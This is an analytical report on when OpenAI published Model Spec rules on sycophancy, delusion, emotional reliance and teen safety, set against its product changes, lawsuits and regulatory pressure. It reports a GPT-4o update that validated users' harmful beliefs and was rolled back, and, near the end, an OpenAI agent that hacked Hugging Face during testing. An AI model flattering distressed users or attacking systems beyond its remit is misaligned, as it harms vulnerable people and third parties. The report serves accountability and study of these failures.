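The fairest single measure of the delay is the 182 days from the rollback to the revised text, because by the time of the rollback OpenAI had seen its own model validate harmful beliefs. Four days later it acknowledged the risks to mental health and emotional over-reliance. Most of the wait was for the retrained model, which appeared 158 days after the rollback. The text followed 24 days later.

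OpenAI could have published the rule 45 days earlier, when it issued another revision of the Model Spec on 12 September. That revision came 137 days after the rollback and 17 days after the Raines sued. In its summary of the changes, OpenAI focused on agents that act on a user's behalf, levels of authority and the model's personality, and did not mention delusion or emotional reliance.

Product changes were fastest where OpenAI could restore an older version. It began withdrawing the GPT-4o update four days after starting to release it. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, in under a week, after its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. No earlier version of ChatGPT handled delusion well, so OpenAI had to train one that did, which it finished 60 days after admitting the problem. When there is no older version to restore, a developer can shorten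 the delay only by looking for the problem sooner.

### Whether the rules run ahead of practice

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it usually writes the Model Spec for a point about zero to three months ahead. The document would then give early notice of how models are about to behave, but it mostly hasn't done so in cases involving distressed or emotionally attached users.

| Rule | Published | First matching practice | Text compared with practice |
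|---|---|---|---|
| Do not be sycophantic | By 12 February 2025 | 7 August 2025: release of GPT-5, trained against a sycophancy score | At least 176 days ahead |
| Do not encourage delusions or reliance | 27 October 2025 | 3 October 2025: retrained model | 24 days behind |
| Under-18 Principles | 18 December 2025 | Late September 2025: parental controls | About 80 days behind |
| No romantic language or claimed feelings with teenagers | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens | Same day |

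Only the last falls within the range. The sycophancy rule came out long before OpenAI released a model that plainly broke it, while the rules on delusion and on teenagers came out after the changes they describe.

OpenAI's explanations support this reading. It said that the October revision made "some of our longstanding goals more explicit", and in December it said that the Under-18 Principles had already guided its work, including parental controls. Both statements describe writing down an existing policy. The March post also describes much of the work on the Model Spec as translation, in which staff turn existing decisions on behaviour and safety into simpler public text. A document written that way will tend to come after internal policy, even if it sometimes comes before the matching changes in the model.

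It is hard to verify that avoiding emotional dependence was a "longstanding" goal at OpenAI. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance before April 2025, but the company did not test models for it before release, and its public rules told the model to avoid winding down conversations. If avoiding dependence was already a goal, it had little visible effect on the testing or the rules.

OpenAI's claim that its published rules are zero to three months ahead of its models is uninformative if "ahead" means only that a model does not fully comply. No model complies perfectly, so by that standard almost any rule would stay ahead of practice forever. The claim can be defended in that sense, because a model released before a rule is published can still fall short of it. On OpenAI's hardest conversations about psychosis and mania, 8% of the October model's responses were still undesired.

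These four cases are also not a fair sample of the Model Spec, because they involve public controversy, where OpenAI had reason to change the product first and explain later. OpenAI may publish rules for new capabilities on the schedule it describes.

The timing of a published rule matters to people outside the company. When Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team in 2025, he could not cite a published rule on delusion because none existed, though he could have cited the rule against sycophancy. Plaintiffs face the same difficulty in court if no relevant rule existed at the time of the harm. Bowen Wan's parents could cite the Model Spec because OpenAI had a rule on medical advice before their daughter died. Companies therefore have a reason to publish late, since a written rule can become evidence against them, but nothing in the record shows that OpenAI delayed for that reason.

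### What prompted each change

Meta's deletion has the clearest cause, because the company said it removed the passages after a reporter asked about them. The cause of the GPT-4o rollback is almost as clear, since users complained in public and OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the problem within three days of the release.

It is harder to say what led to the October 2025 rules. OpenAI was already working on the problem before the obvious candidate, the *Raine* lawsuit, which came two months before the rules. The company made its admission on 4 August, and it says its safety report for GPT-5, released on 7 August, mentioned efforts to build better tests for mental and emotional distress. The lawsuit may still have sped up the work or secured more people for it.

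The wording of the October text, more than its timing, suggests that OpenAI turned its August commitments into rules. On 4 August, OpenAI used the example of a user asking whether to break up with their boyfriend, and almost the same question appears in the October text. On 26 August, it described a user who felt invincible after two nights without sleep. In the October text, the user who wants to fly to Iceland has also gone two nights without sleep. These matches do not show what prompted the commitments, though in August OpenAI cited recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises.

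Research seems to have influenced the new rule's content more than its timing. OpenAI says its taxonomy for emotional reliance builds on its earlier work in the area, and both the taxonomy and the rule define the harm by its effect on a person's other relationships. But the trial with MIT was public for seven months before the rule appeared, so OpenAI could have written the rule in the spring if research alone had been enough.

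The rules for teenagers have too many possible causes to attribute them to any one. The headline of Curry (2025), *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, presents the December principles as a response to outside pressure. They came after the *Raine* lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission's order to seven chatbot companies and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, and 14 days before California's law on companion chatbots took effect. OpenAI's announcement credits developmental science and expert advice, and does not mention a lawsuit or a law.

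A rule that appears shortly after a lawsuit may be a response to it, but the timing alone is weak evidence because so many events put pressure on chatbot makers in this period. Between mid-August 2025 and 1 January 2026, there were at least eight lawsuits, official orders, new laws and press investigations, or about one every 18 days. If such events occurred at random at that rate, a randomly chosen date would have about a 54% chance of falling within two weeks after one of them.

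OpenAI says its revisions are usually driven by public feedback, problems found in development, changes in policy, and new capabilities or products. Lawsuits and regulators are not on the list, but both could lead to a change in policy, so the list does not settle the matter either. Dated internal drafts would show when staff first proposed a rule on delusion and who objected, and the coordinated lawsuits in California may eventually make some of those drafts public.

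Pressure over mental health probably had little to do with the timing of the October 2026 rewrite. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places the rewrite in the context of the scrutiny that followed when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's own explanation also concerns models that take more consequential actions in the world. The new guidance on memory and on telling people what they want to hear may still help distressed users.
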